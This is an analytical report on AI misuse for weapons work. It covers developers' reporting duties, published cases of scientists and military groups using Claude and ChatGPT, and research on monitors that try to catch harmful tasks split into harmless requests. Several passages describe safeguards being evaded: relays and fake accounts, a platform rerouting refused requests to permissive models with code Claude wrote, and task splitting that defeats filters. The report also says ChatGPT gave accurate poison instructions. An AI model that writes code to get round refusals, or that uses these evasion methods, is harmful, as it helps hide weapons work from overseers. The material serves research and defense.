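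Waiting to report users until harm is imminent would also waste the early warning that Anthropic says it can give governments. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, notes that people can now do much of their early learning in chatbot conversations that outsiders can hardly see. A developer may see this early stage but lose track of the user who moves to a workshop or to a model on a private computer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy criticises mandatory reporting as a "last-resort mechanism" that operates only once harm is imminent. That criticism applies to any imminence test and is especially serious for a pathogen that could spread before the police find its maker.

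OpenAI banned hundreds of ChatGPT users after they asked about poisons and biological weapons, but did not report them to the authorities. No American federal law required it to, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). A rule that companies report only imminent threats could also leave users unreported even when reviewers believed them to be dangerous, since someone can ask how to make a poison without naming a victim.

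Dropping the test would create a different problem, because a weapons project without a target or date can look much like legitimate research. For example, to test a chatbot's safeguards, the GNET article's author posed as a crime writer and asked it about ways of spreading a virus. A developer with a low reporting threshold might have reported the author.

A more suitable test for slow projects would be based on how much harm the weapon could do, how far the user has progressed and what evidence there is of a hostile purpose, and would not require a date for an attack. Developing a biological weapon is a crime in the United States even if the maker has not chosen a target, and banks already report suspected crimes whether or not harm is imminent. The AI developer would still need evidence of purpose, which a competent scientist may never put in writing.

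### Between a ban and a call to the police

Several proposals would let companies pass on a warning without triggering a police visit to the user's home. Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported* recommends an independent digital safety commission, whose trained threat assessors would receive the most worrying cases. This would avoid "an immediate armed police response" and take the decision away from the company. The article also calls for privacy law to specify what a developer may disclose, arguing that the present uncertainty rewards companies for doing nothing.

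Diab compares such a body with Canada's financial intelligence unit, which receives reports from banks and decides what to pass to the police. He agrees that it could reduce over-reporting and make someone accountable, but objects that it would still depend on software scanning millions of private conversations and would still be judging fragments. The second objection would weaken if the body could compare reports from several developers with other records, but it would then hold a great deal of sensitive information about innocent people. To handle weapons cases, the body would also need biologists, chemists and engineers, since an expert in violent behaviour can't tell a vaccine project from an attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous.

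Canada's more modest bill would require companies to disclose any criteria they have for notifying the police, a requirement that Geist (2026) welcomed in June. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new commission would also issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Companies would still decide whether to report a user, but outsiders could judge them against a public standard.

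A developer could also send the authorities an anonymised pattern report, which describes a type of misuse without naming the user. For example, it might describe several accounts in one region that had moved from general questions to a particular stage of weapons work. If the pattern matched an existing investigation, the police could seek a court order for the names. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 takes a somewhat similar approach. According to CybersecAsia, it would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including those involving biological and chemical threats, within seven days. Anonymised reports can inform a government about a trend, but they can't stop a particular person, and removing a name does little to protect a scientist in a very small field.

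Developers can also warn one another, as Anthropic already does. This is the most direct way to deal with a banned user who moves to a competitor, and it does not involve the police. But one company's mistake could lock an innocent user out of every major model. A shared warning should therefore include enough evidence for the company receiving it to make its own decision, and the user needs a way to correct the error everywhere. Sharing warnings does not stop a user who has moved to an open-weight model, or one who already has the instructions and is buying parts.

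### Evidence that would settle the dispute

How sure a developer should be before reporting someone depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a reported user is really planning harm, *B* the average harm that a correct report prevents, and *C* the average harm that a mistaken report causes. Reporting does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a correct report prevents 99 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, the developer should report when *p* is above 1%. If sending reports to a specialist body cut the harm of a mistake to a tenth, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. A developer might therefore reasonably report a suspected biological weapon on weaker evidence than a threat to break someone's windows.

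Nobody has good values for these quantities. *B* should include only harm that would have occurred despite the ban and despite what the police already knew. In Tumbler Ridge the police already knew a lot, so a report might not have prevented the attack. A better way to measure the yield of reports would be to follow reported users and similar users whom a company had only banned, then compare the two groups. According to Diab, OpenAI has agreed to re-examine past cases under its new criteria. This review could show how many more reports the criteria produce, but not how many attacks those reports prevent.

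The harm of false reports is harder to measure, because a person who decides not to ask a question leaves no record. Authorities could at least publish how many visits found nothing and how many led to injury or detention. Surveys could ask researchers whether they now avoid certain subjects.

A duty to report could lead police to investigate fewer real plots if they receive more reports than they can handle. Suppose a police unit can investigate 500 reports a year and receives 500, five of which concern real plots, so it investigates all five. A new law then raises the total to 5,000 reports, including 15 real plots. If the unit can't tell which reports are serious and picks 500 at random, it will on average investigate only 1.5 real plots. Better sorting could change that result, but Diab warns that police already face large volumes of digital evidence, and few local forces employ anyone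 who could assess a biology project.

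## What developers have reported about weapons work on their services

The arguments about bans and police reports rely on a small number of published cases, and most of the detailed ones about weapons come from a document Anthropic published in September 2026. It describes operations the company had shut down since the previous December, including five involving biology and six involving conventional weapons. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company of any kind had yet published evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons.

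The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic describes the people in the biological cases as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them.

### Five biological cases

The investigation of the virus researchers' platform began in May 2026 with a request that Claude never answered. Someone wanted help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants proposed to look for changes that would make the virus more harmful. Such work can help people design vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more dangerous pathogen. Because chikungunya already circulates naturally, health officials would struggle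 to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. Details in the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic kept investigating because of both the subject and the military setting.

Many of the scientists using the platform were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and its zero-retention channel hid what they asked. But the platform's builders also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and fake accounts outside that channel, which is probably why Anthropic could learn so much about how the service worked. The builders described academic researchers as customers sensitive to being blocked. To keep them satisfied, they added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), a physician who writes a health newsletter, notes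 in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered the requests.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. The operator also rerouted the service's biology questions to more permissive models and tested the change to confirm that questions Claude would reject no longer reached it. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

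Meanwhile the chikungunya research advanced. Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, and Anthropic inferred from these documents that the scientists had moved beyond seeking funding. In September Anthropic was still finding and banning accounts connected with the platform. Anthropic does not estimate how much Claude contributed to the research. The help it documents after the ban consisted of editing and software, so any substantial scientific advice the scientists received probably came from another developer's model, whose answers Anthropic could not read.

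Also in May, Anthropic discovered that a scientist outside the United States had been using Claude to plan research on highly pathogenic bird flu. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, and hardly anyone is immune, but the viruses do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The scientist was studying how the viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease outside the respiratory tract. Health officials could use the answers to recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but somebody could also use them to create one, and the experiments could cause a laboratory accident.

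Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to this scientist, who worked at a credible institution but hid their location and identity. Over several weeks, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data and the wording of drafts. Anthropic judged the plan to be at a very early stage, but the labels on some of the genetic data suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus.

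All these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, on Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. This is the only one of the five cases with an explicit estimate of uplift. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, and much smaller than a more capable model would have given. The estimate is plausible for such weak models, but Anthropic's list of what Claude helped with includes coming up with and designing studies, which most scientists would not call clerical. Anthropic banned the account and does not report whether the scientist came back.

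One user of the reseller relay with more than a dozen customers had Claude Opus 5 write all of a different grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics and contingency plans. It proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory that had high-containment facilities and planned to use live virus. The study would identify genes the virus uses to shut down an immune defence, then confirm that removing one of them makes the virus milder in mice.

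Because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, Claude helped and the classifiers did not intervene. Anthropic included the case because the same knowledge is just as useful for preserving or strengthening the virus's defences. Of the five cases, this one contains the most complete work by a strong model. It is also one of the easiest to explain innocently, since scientists routinely weaken viruses to develop vaccines. The signs of concealment that Anthropic lists, such as a throwaway email address and logins shared with banned accounts, concern the relay's operator and reveal little about the applicant.

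The two remaining scientists worked on venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Many such compounds have medical uses. For example, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now give tiny doses of it for migraines. One of the scientists built a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals, then a system for designing new versions of them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that paralyse. Some of the paralysing molecules derive from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules.

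In that case, Anthropic learned from material the scientist had shared with Claude that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. International assessments had already raised concerns about the same class of toxins in that country, and about the use of AI to turn them into weapons. This background is stronger evidence than anything in the requests, though it concerns the country's record rather than the scientist's plans.

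The other toxin researcher redesigned various toxins under a national research programme, mostly with therapeutic aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization prioritises for epidemic research. When Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to describe the toxin and the viral protein vaguely. Anthropic cites this as an example of users inadvertently revealing secrets that could help people defend against a threat.

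The classifier blocked little of the toxin work. Anthropic banned both researchers in May for evading its regional restrictions. The company does not name the models they used, estimate what Claude added to their work, or report whether they returned.

Five selected cases cannot show how common such work is. The closest thing to a wider count is Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. In those, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had this potential. The review covered only institutions that already worried the company, so it does not give a rate for Claude's users in general.

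### What outside experts made of the biological cases

Gounder asked Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme. He said nobody could tell from the report whether or how the research was related to one. All the pathogens Anthropic discussed occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so he did not find it suspicious that scientists were studying them. The involvement of a military institute did not prove much either, since the American military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops.

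Koblentz accepted that people who evade access controls may be working on a secret programme, but they may also be scientists who want the best available tools for their research and careers. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of secret weapons work. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases "are compatible with legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks".

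This objection works well against most of the evidence of concealment, because anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude. It is weaker against the toxin researcher's request for vague progress reports, because a regional block gives nobody a reason to obscure a toxin's name. The researcher may have been trying to avoid the classifier or following a confidentiality rule, and both explanations are compatible with civilian research.

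Anthropic concluded that people associated with states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its controls. It did not conclude that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* was less cautious, reporting that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Because the people concerned may be innocent, the risk of such careless reporting is one practical reason to withhold their names.

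Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but complained that both steps were voluntary. No American policy requires developers to have their models assessed for dangerous biological capabilities, and Gounder adds that no law required Anthropic to build the classifier or release the report. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, an article by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) for the news site Axios, Inglesby also said that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Such a review would test what a model can do, but it would not necessarily reveal how well a company watches its accounts, which is the part of Anthropic's work that the five cases describe.

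### Rockets, drones and procurement

The conventional-weapons cases are less ambiguous because ballistic missiles have no medical uses. Three of the six groups worked from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. For most of them, Anthropic says only that it found the activity during internal investigations into suspected weapons development, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter, a human reviewer or a tip first alerted the company.

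Besides the guided rocket, the cell in northern Yemen was working on plans for a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and for a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. With the tool's help, the group developed software to steer and stabilise a flying vehicle, and ran simulated flights.

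Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group concealed what the software was for and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's report also gives a rough measure of how much splitting work this way can matter, from the case of an Iranian user who divided malware development into tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The figure can't be applied directly to rockets because malware is a different field.

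The Yemeni group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Few published cases contain such clear evidence that a project had moved from computer work to a field test, and the group got that far before Anthropic cut it off. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, but acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme. It banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners, but it had no control over the simulation tools the group had already built for offline use.

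The Moscow procurement manager's business was broader than that of a buyer of weapon parts. The manager was looking for magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The work also included a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard and a search for computer and encryption systems on the state's defence purchasing platform. Much of this could be the work of an ordinary trading company. Claude drafted supplier emails in three languages and used browser tools to collect prices for about 40 items per tender and keep the spreadsheets up to date.

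The emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation and hid who would use the goods. For the sensors, the manager claimed that the customer did civilian biomedical work. The briefings to the director, by contrast, called the transit country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Anthropic could see both versions because the manager used the same account for both, an advantage it can't count on. A more careful buyer would have kept the briefings away from Claude, leaving only the mundane requests for Anthropic to see.

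Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm that every order was for the Russian government or its defence industry. It banned the account and set up monitoring to detect attempts to open new ones.

The small Russian team with nine linked accounts wrote software for a swarm of armed drones. They designed it to choose targets, including people, and to order a detonation without a human decision. They tested the swarm in simulation, loaded code onto real circuit boards, and repeatedly used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the demonstration target. The team claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic assessed them as freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs and had ties to a regional university.

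A user in China had Claude draft a technical specification for a system to intercept torpedoes, along with a proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version. The user claimed to work for a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was probably connected with a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to sell to the Chinese navy, but could not identify the company.

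Another user in China built a set of about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and took it through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, among them a command bunker and major air bases. Account data and flagged content linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user also connected the software to a separate model running on an internal network, so the project would still have had AI after a ban from Claude.

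In the last Chinese case, the user sought intelligence about weapons rather than help designing them. The user, who described leading a three-person team, asked Claude over dozens of sessions about foreign microwave weapons that disable drones and the companies that supply their parts. Claude helped turn this material, which came from public sources, into briefings for senior officials. An academic or a defence journalist might do much of the same research, so the briefings' intended readers mattered more here than the questions the user asked.

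In the four cases where people were developing weapons, they already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it, unlike a beginner who needs a chatbot to explain every step. Claude helped by saving them programming and writing time, which Anthropic says shortened the schedule of the torpedo project.

### What has emerged about ChatGPT

OpenAI's threat reports from February and June 2026 contain no weapons cases. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, fake law firms, suspicious approaches to American officials and policy analysts, and covert influence campaigns. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two networks of accounts, probably run from China, that criticised American data centres and tariffs. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it continued to see hostile users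 add AI to old methods to move faster, "not gain novel offensive capability".

The Wall Street Journal first reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had also banned hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Its sources were current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". ChatGPT had given the instructions patiently, at a level suited to a high-school student. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers cases it considers credible real-world dangers to law enforcement.

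The Decoder also reports, from the same story, that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If that account is right, some of the dangerous answers resulted from a choice about how many legitimate users to inconvenience, and the bans applied to people who had already received those answers.

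The figure of "hundreds" may cover a few months or a whole year, because Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer onwards. The experts' verdict on accuracy doesn't establish uplift, because an accurate answer adds little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Pearl cites a New York Times story about members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who reportedly asked a chatbot how to adapt motorcycles for jumping and used them in an attack. Pearl suggests that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much.

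The amateurs whom OpenAI banned from ChatGPT may be closer to what specialists fear than the professional scientists in Anthropic's report. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger in AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The public knows almost nothing about the banned amateurs, whereas Anthropic described the professionals' cases in detail.

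### Limits of threat reports as evidence

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They show what some people have tried, but not what share of weapons-related misuse comes from state laboratories, armed groups or lone individuals. The company has been more systematic about hacking. In a separate study, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched them against a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. These accounts were also a selection, since Anthropic included only those with enough detail, but 832 cases are enough to reveal trends. Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. No developer has published a comparable study of accounts banned for weapons work.

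How a company finds cases also affects which ones it reports. All five biological cases involved people evading regional restrictions, and all six conventional weapons cases came from China, Russia or Yemen. None involved someone plotting alone in a country where Claude is freely available. Such people may be rare, or Anthropic may have dealt with them without publishing anything. But a user who hides behind a relay gives investigators a reason to look at the account that someone in Ohio paying with their own card does not. The published cases could therefore exaggerate the role of foreign institutions even if Anthropic described each one correctly.

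Outsiders have no good way to check the descriptions. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence about the country. Anthropic withheld the names needed to do this, with good reason, because the scientists may be innocent and a detailed account could help somebody repeat the work. Readers can check OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns more easily because the campaigns left public traces. OpenAI could print screenshots of the posts and rate their reach on a published scale, and readers could look for the accounts. Weapons research in a private laboratory leaves no such traces. A company could let independent specialists read the full evidence in confidence and publish their verdict. This seems feasible, since experts have already reviewed ChatGPT exchanges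 about poisons, according to the Journal's story.

Much of the evidence also consists of what users typed, and people exaggerate or lie to chatbots. In its February report, OpenAI warns that its main evidence for the impact of two scams was the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify. Anthropic had the same problem with the drone team's claims about funding. Investigators have to decide which claims to believe, since a claim of military backing might be a boast and a claim of a medical purpose might be a cover story.

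Uplift is harder still to establish from an account's history. Measuring it would require a comparison with what the same people could have done without the model, and the company sees only what they did with it. For some of the conventional weapons, Anthropic rated each system's maturity on a standard engineering scale, which describes how far the project had progressed. But a skilled team might have reached the same stage a few months later with a textbook and another programmer. Uplift estimates by the company that sells the model deserve extra caution, because a low estimate makes the product look safe and a high one can make the company's warnings and safeguards look more necessary.

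Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic's report also appeared two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation, saying that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A report full of disrupted operations could reassure investors and critics. Yet Anthropic also published facts that embarrass it, including the operator's quick return and the code Claude wrote to help the platform route around Claude's refusals. Those admissions make the individual cases more credible, but they do less to support the broader conclusions, because Anthropic uses the cases to argue for data retention and trusted access, which it was already introducing.

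The largest gap in these reports is the people no developer noticed. Suppose a company has found 20 weapons projects on its service. It has missed five if it detects 80% of such projects and 180 if it detects 10%, but its report would look the same in both cases.

Developers could roughly estimate how many weapons projects they miss by comparing lists of those they have found, as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one company found 20 projects, another found 15, and five appeared on both lists, the second company caught a quarter of the projects known to the first. If it also caught a quarter of all projects, the total would be about 60. The method would cover only people who use both services, and the companies would have to compile their lists before exchanging any tips. The true number would probably be higher, because someone careful enough to escape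 one company's monitoring is likely to escape the other's too.

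## Whether monitors can recognise a hazardous task split into harmless requests

A monitor has the best chance of recognising a weapons project split into harmless requests when the user sends them all from one account and the developer keeps the full history. If the requests are spread over unconnected accounts, the project is harder to recognise because someone first has to link them. But better linking would help little if monitors couldn't recognise a project even from a full history.

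### Why an accurate filter still fails

A stateless filter checks only the current message, so it must treat a chemistry student and a bomb-maker the same way if they type the same question. If the question is harmless in itself, the filter should allow it. Even a filter that classifies every message correctly will therefore allow every part of a project that a bomb-maker has split into harmless questions. A stricter filter could block those questions only by also blocking students who ask them.

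In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how splitting harmful tasks into pieces changes how often AI agents (models that carry out work with software tools) refuse and complete them. Their test set, DecompBench, has 253 tasks, all of them crimes inside a simulated company's computer systems, such as falsifying audit records. None involved weapons. Seven agents received each task whole and then in about six pieces, with the conversation history cleared after each piece. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They completed at most 3% of the tasks when whole and 43% to 68% when split.

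The researchers also ran the pieces through three separate filters, which passed about 97% of them. When they checked a sample of 150 pieces by hand, they agreed with each filter at least 94% of the time. The filters would therefore have let most of the crimes through even though they judged nearly all the individual pieces correctly.

Real offenders also ask for help in pieces. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not ask it how to build a bomb.

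In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos reported on cybercriminals' prompt logs, which the criminals had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The criminals got past the models' safeguards in several ways, including splitting risky work across sessions and files. Infosecurity Magazine featured this method in its headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, but Talos gave no count of how often criminals used it. Many criminals simply claimed to own the systems they were attacking.

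### Where the idea came from

David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no system of refusals could guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of parts that a well-behaved model would help with. Two research groups tested this argument in experiments the following year.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that accepts them. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part of each task and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The tasks did not involve biology, but the result matters for any developer that monitors accounts, because even a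 complete record of a user's activity on its service may contain only the harmless part of the work.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much dangerous knowledge a model reveals through harmless answers. They used biology and chemistry questions that a filter had flagged as unsafe, taken from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A small model sent related, innocent-looking questions to a larger one, then tried the original question again. If the small model's confidence in the right answer rose from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the researchers defined the leak as *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀). The first factor makes the leak large only when the small model ends up fairly sure. Confidence grows ninefold whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009, but the first rise counts as a leak a hundred times larger.

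In biology, one small model extracted an average leak of 0.95 this way. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, it extracted only 0.43 and set off the filters more than three times as often. The researchers also proved that any defence that caps the leak must make the model less useful to honest users. Their example is a system that sometimes returns an empty answer, to honest and malicious users alike, with a probability that depends on how much the real answer could give away.

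### How stateful monitors work

The simplest way to use a user's history is with a sequential monitor, which rereads all the user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates whether together they serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025, along with a dataset of split tasks called DecomposedHarm.

If a monitor rereads a user's whole history each time a request arrives, it will have processed *n*(*n* + 1)/2 requests, counting repeats, by the time the user has sent *n*. For a user with 1,000 requests, that is about 500,000. Brown and colleagues reduced the work by keeping only the 30 most suspicious requests in a buffer. A small filter scores every request as it arrives, and a second model then reads the buffer and decides whether the user looks harmful. For the same 1,000 requests, the second model would process about 30,000, counting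 repeats.

A running summary also reduces how much the monitor has to read. One model summarises what the user has done so far, and the monitor judges the summary. But the model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. In the invented case of the man planning to attack a public event, a summary might well leave out his question about how couriers handle heavy parcels.

Retrieval works more like a search engine. The system converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, stores it, and compares each new request with the stored ones. Ordinary measures of similarity help little here, because a question about parcels has almost nothing in common with a question about when a square is busy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, therefore trained their system on thousands of harmful goals they had already split up, so it learned to place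 the pieces of one goal close together. A new request close enough to an earlier one raises an alarm, unless it nearly repeats a past request, in which case it gets that request's verdict. The first piece of a project always passes, because there is no earlier piece to compare it with.

Developers can also group similar transcripts and have a stronger model or a person read the groups that look unusual. This suits a company that doesn't know what misuse to look for. Brown and colleagues mention 2024 work by Tamkin and colleagues on groups of users, but none of the benchmarks measures how often grouping transcripts finds a split task.

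Any of these designs can fail if it averages the risk scores in a conversation. Suppose a monitor rates each of the man's five questions 2 out of 10 for risk. The average is also 2, the same as for a tourist who asks five slightly odd questions, so it misses the danger, which lies in how the man's questions fit together. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that averages of this kind can't be sufficient. Giving a monitor more history doesn't automatically help either. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, cite an experiment in which an AI agent hid a forbidden task across a series of software changes. Monitors that merely received more history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

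### How much the history helps

Brown and colleagues ran the most relevant test for biological weapons. From 4,800 computer-generated biology questions, they kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong, less restricted models answered the same way. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these correctly when asked directly. The attacker got about half of them right by splitting them up and using GPT-5's help on the pieces.

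The researchers then tried to detect the attacker. For comparison, they used pieces of WMDP questions, which leading models answer freely. Both kinds of user were therefore asking about sensitive subjects, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

Each monitor's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard filter scored 0.60 on single requests, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. Adding the buffer of suspicious requests raised the trained filter's score only to 0.79, but raised that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86.

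The larger model's gain suggests that a user's history helps a monitor more if the monitor can reason about it. Llama-3-70B dates from 2024, so a developer could probably do better today with a newer model. The researchers assembled each simulated user's history by sampling prompts, so it lacked the order and purpose that might make a real project easier to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues found a larger benefit, in a benchmark released in October 2026. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, each already split into requests, and had a model write the agent's side of the conversation and simulate its tools. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that reread the whole conversation caught 95.6%.

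The monitor without history did well because these agents eventually do something plainly wrong, such as emailing stolen passwords to an attacker. Someone building a weapon takes the equivalent step in a workshop, outside the conversation. The benchmark is also limited because one model wrote every conversation, and the researchers caution that their results don't show how monitors would perform against a deliberate adversary.

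Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a harder test, in chemistry and cybersecurity, in *One Turn Too Late*. An automated attacker questioned a leading model, adapting to each reply, until it had enough information to achieve a harmful goal. The researchers collected 8,000 such conversations and 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical language. They compared existing monitors with TurnGate, a small model they trained on part of this collection. TurnGate reads the conversation so far and the answer the user is about to receive.

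| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, reading the conversation | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard, reading a summary | 99.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen Guard, reading the conversation | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen Guard, reading a summary | 81.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's requests | 41.2% | 35.2% |
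| TurnGate | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Giving the off-the-shelf safety filters Llama Guard and Qwen Guard the history of earlier requests helped very little. Summaries didn't make them effective either, but a small model wrote those summaries, so this is only weak evidence that a powerful model's summaries would fail too. TurnGate did far better than GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that had no special training for the task.

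A rough way to compare monitors is to subtract the share of harmless conversations they flag from the share of harmful ones they catch. By that measure, rereading scores 86 points in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. A similar monitor in the table, which rereads only the user's requests, scores 24. Much of the gap is probably because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose harmless conversations that resemble attacks. A monitor for weapons work would face the same difficulty, since the innocent users most likely to trigger it are chemists, virologists and aerospace engineers.

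Retrieval produced far fewer false alarms than a sequential monitor in a test by Sun and colleagues. They used a stream drawn from 3.6 million requests, most of them harmless, with harmful goals taken from general safety benchmarks. Their retrieval system caught at least one piece of about 77% of the harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, even though it had no information about who sent each request. A sequential monitor run on the same data flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

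These rates are per request, not per person, so at 0.2% someone who sends 500 harmless requests would trigger one false alarm on average. Catching one piece of a project also doesn't necessarily stop it. But the system handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, over ten times as many as the sequential monitor. At that speed, a developer could run something like it on every account and use the slower methods only on the accounts it flags.

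### Whether the alarm comes in time

Even a monitor that recognises a harmful project may do so too late. Shen and colleagues define the critical moment as the first turn at which the answer, if delivered, would give a capable person enough help to carry out the harmful goal. That moment depends on the answers as well as the questions, because a vague reply to a dangerous question may add nothing. TurnGate blocked 41% of the harmful conversations at that turn and another 41% before it.

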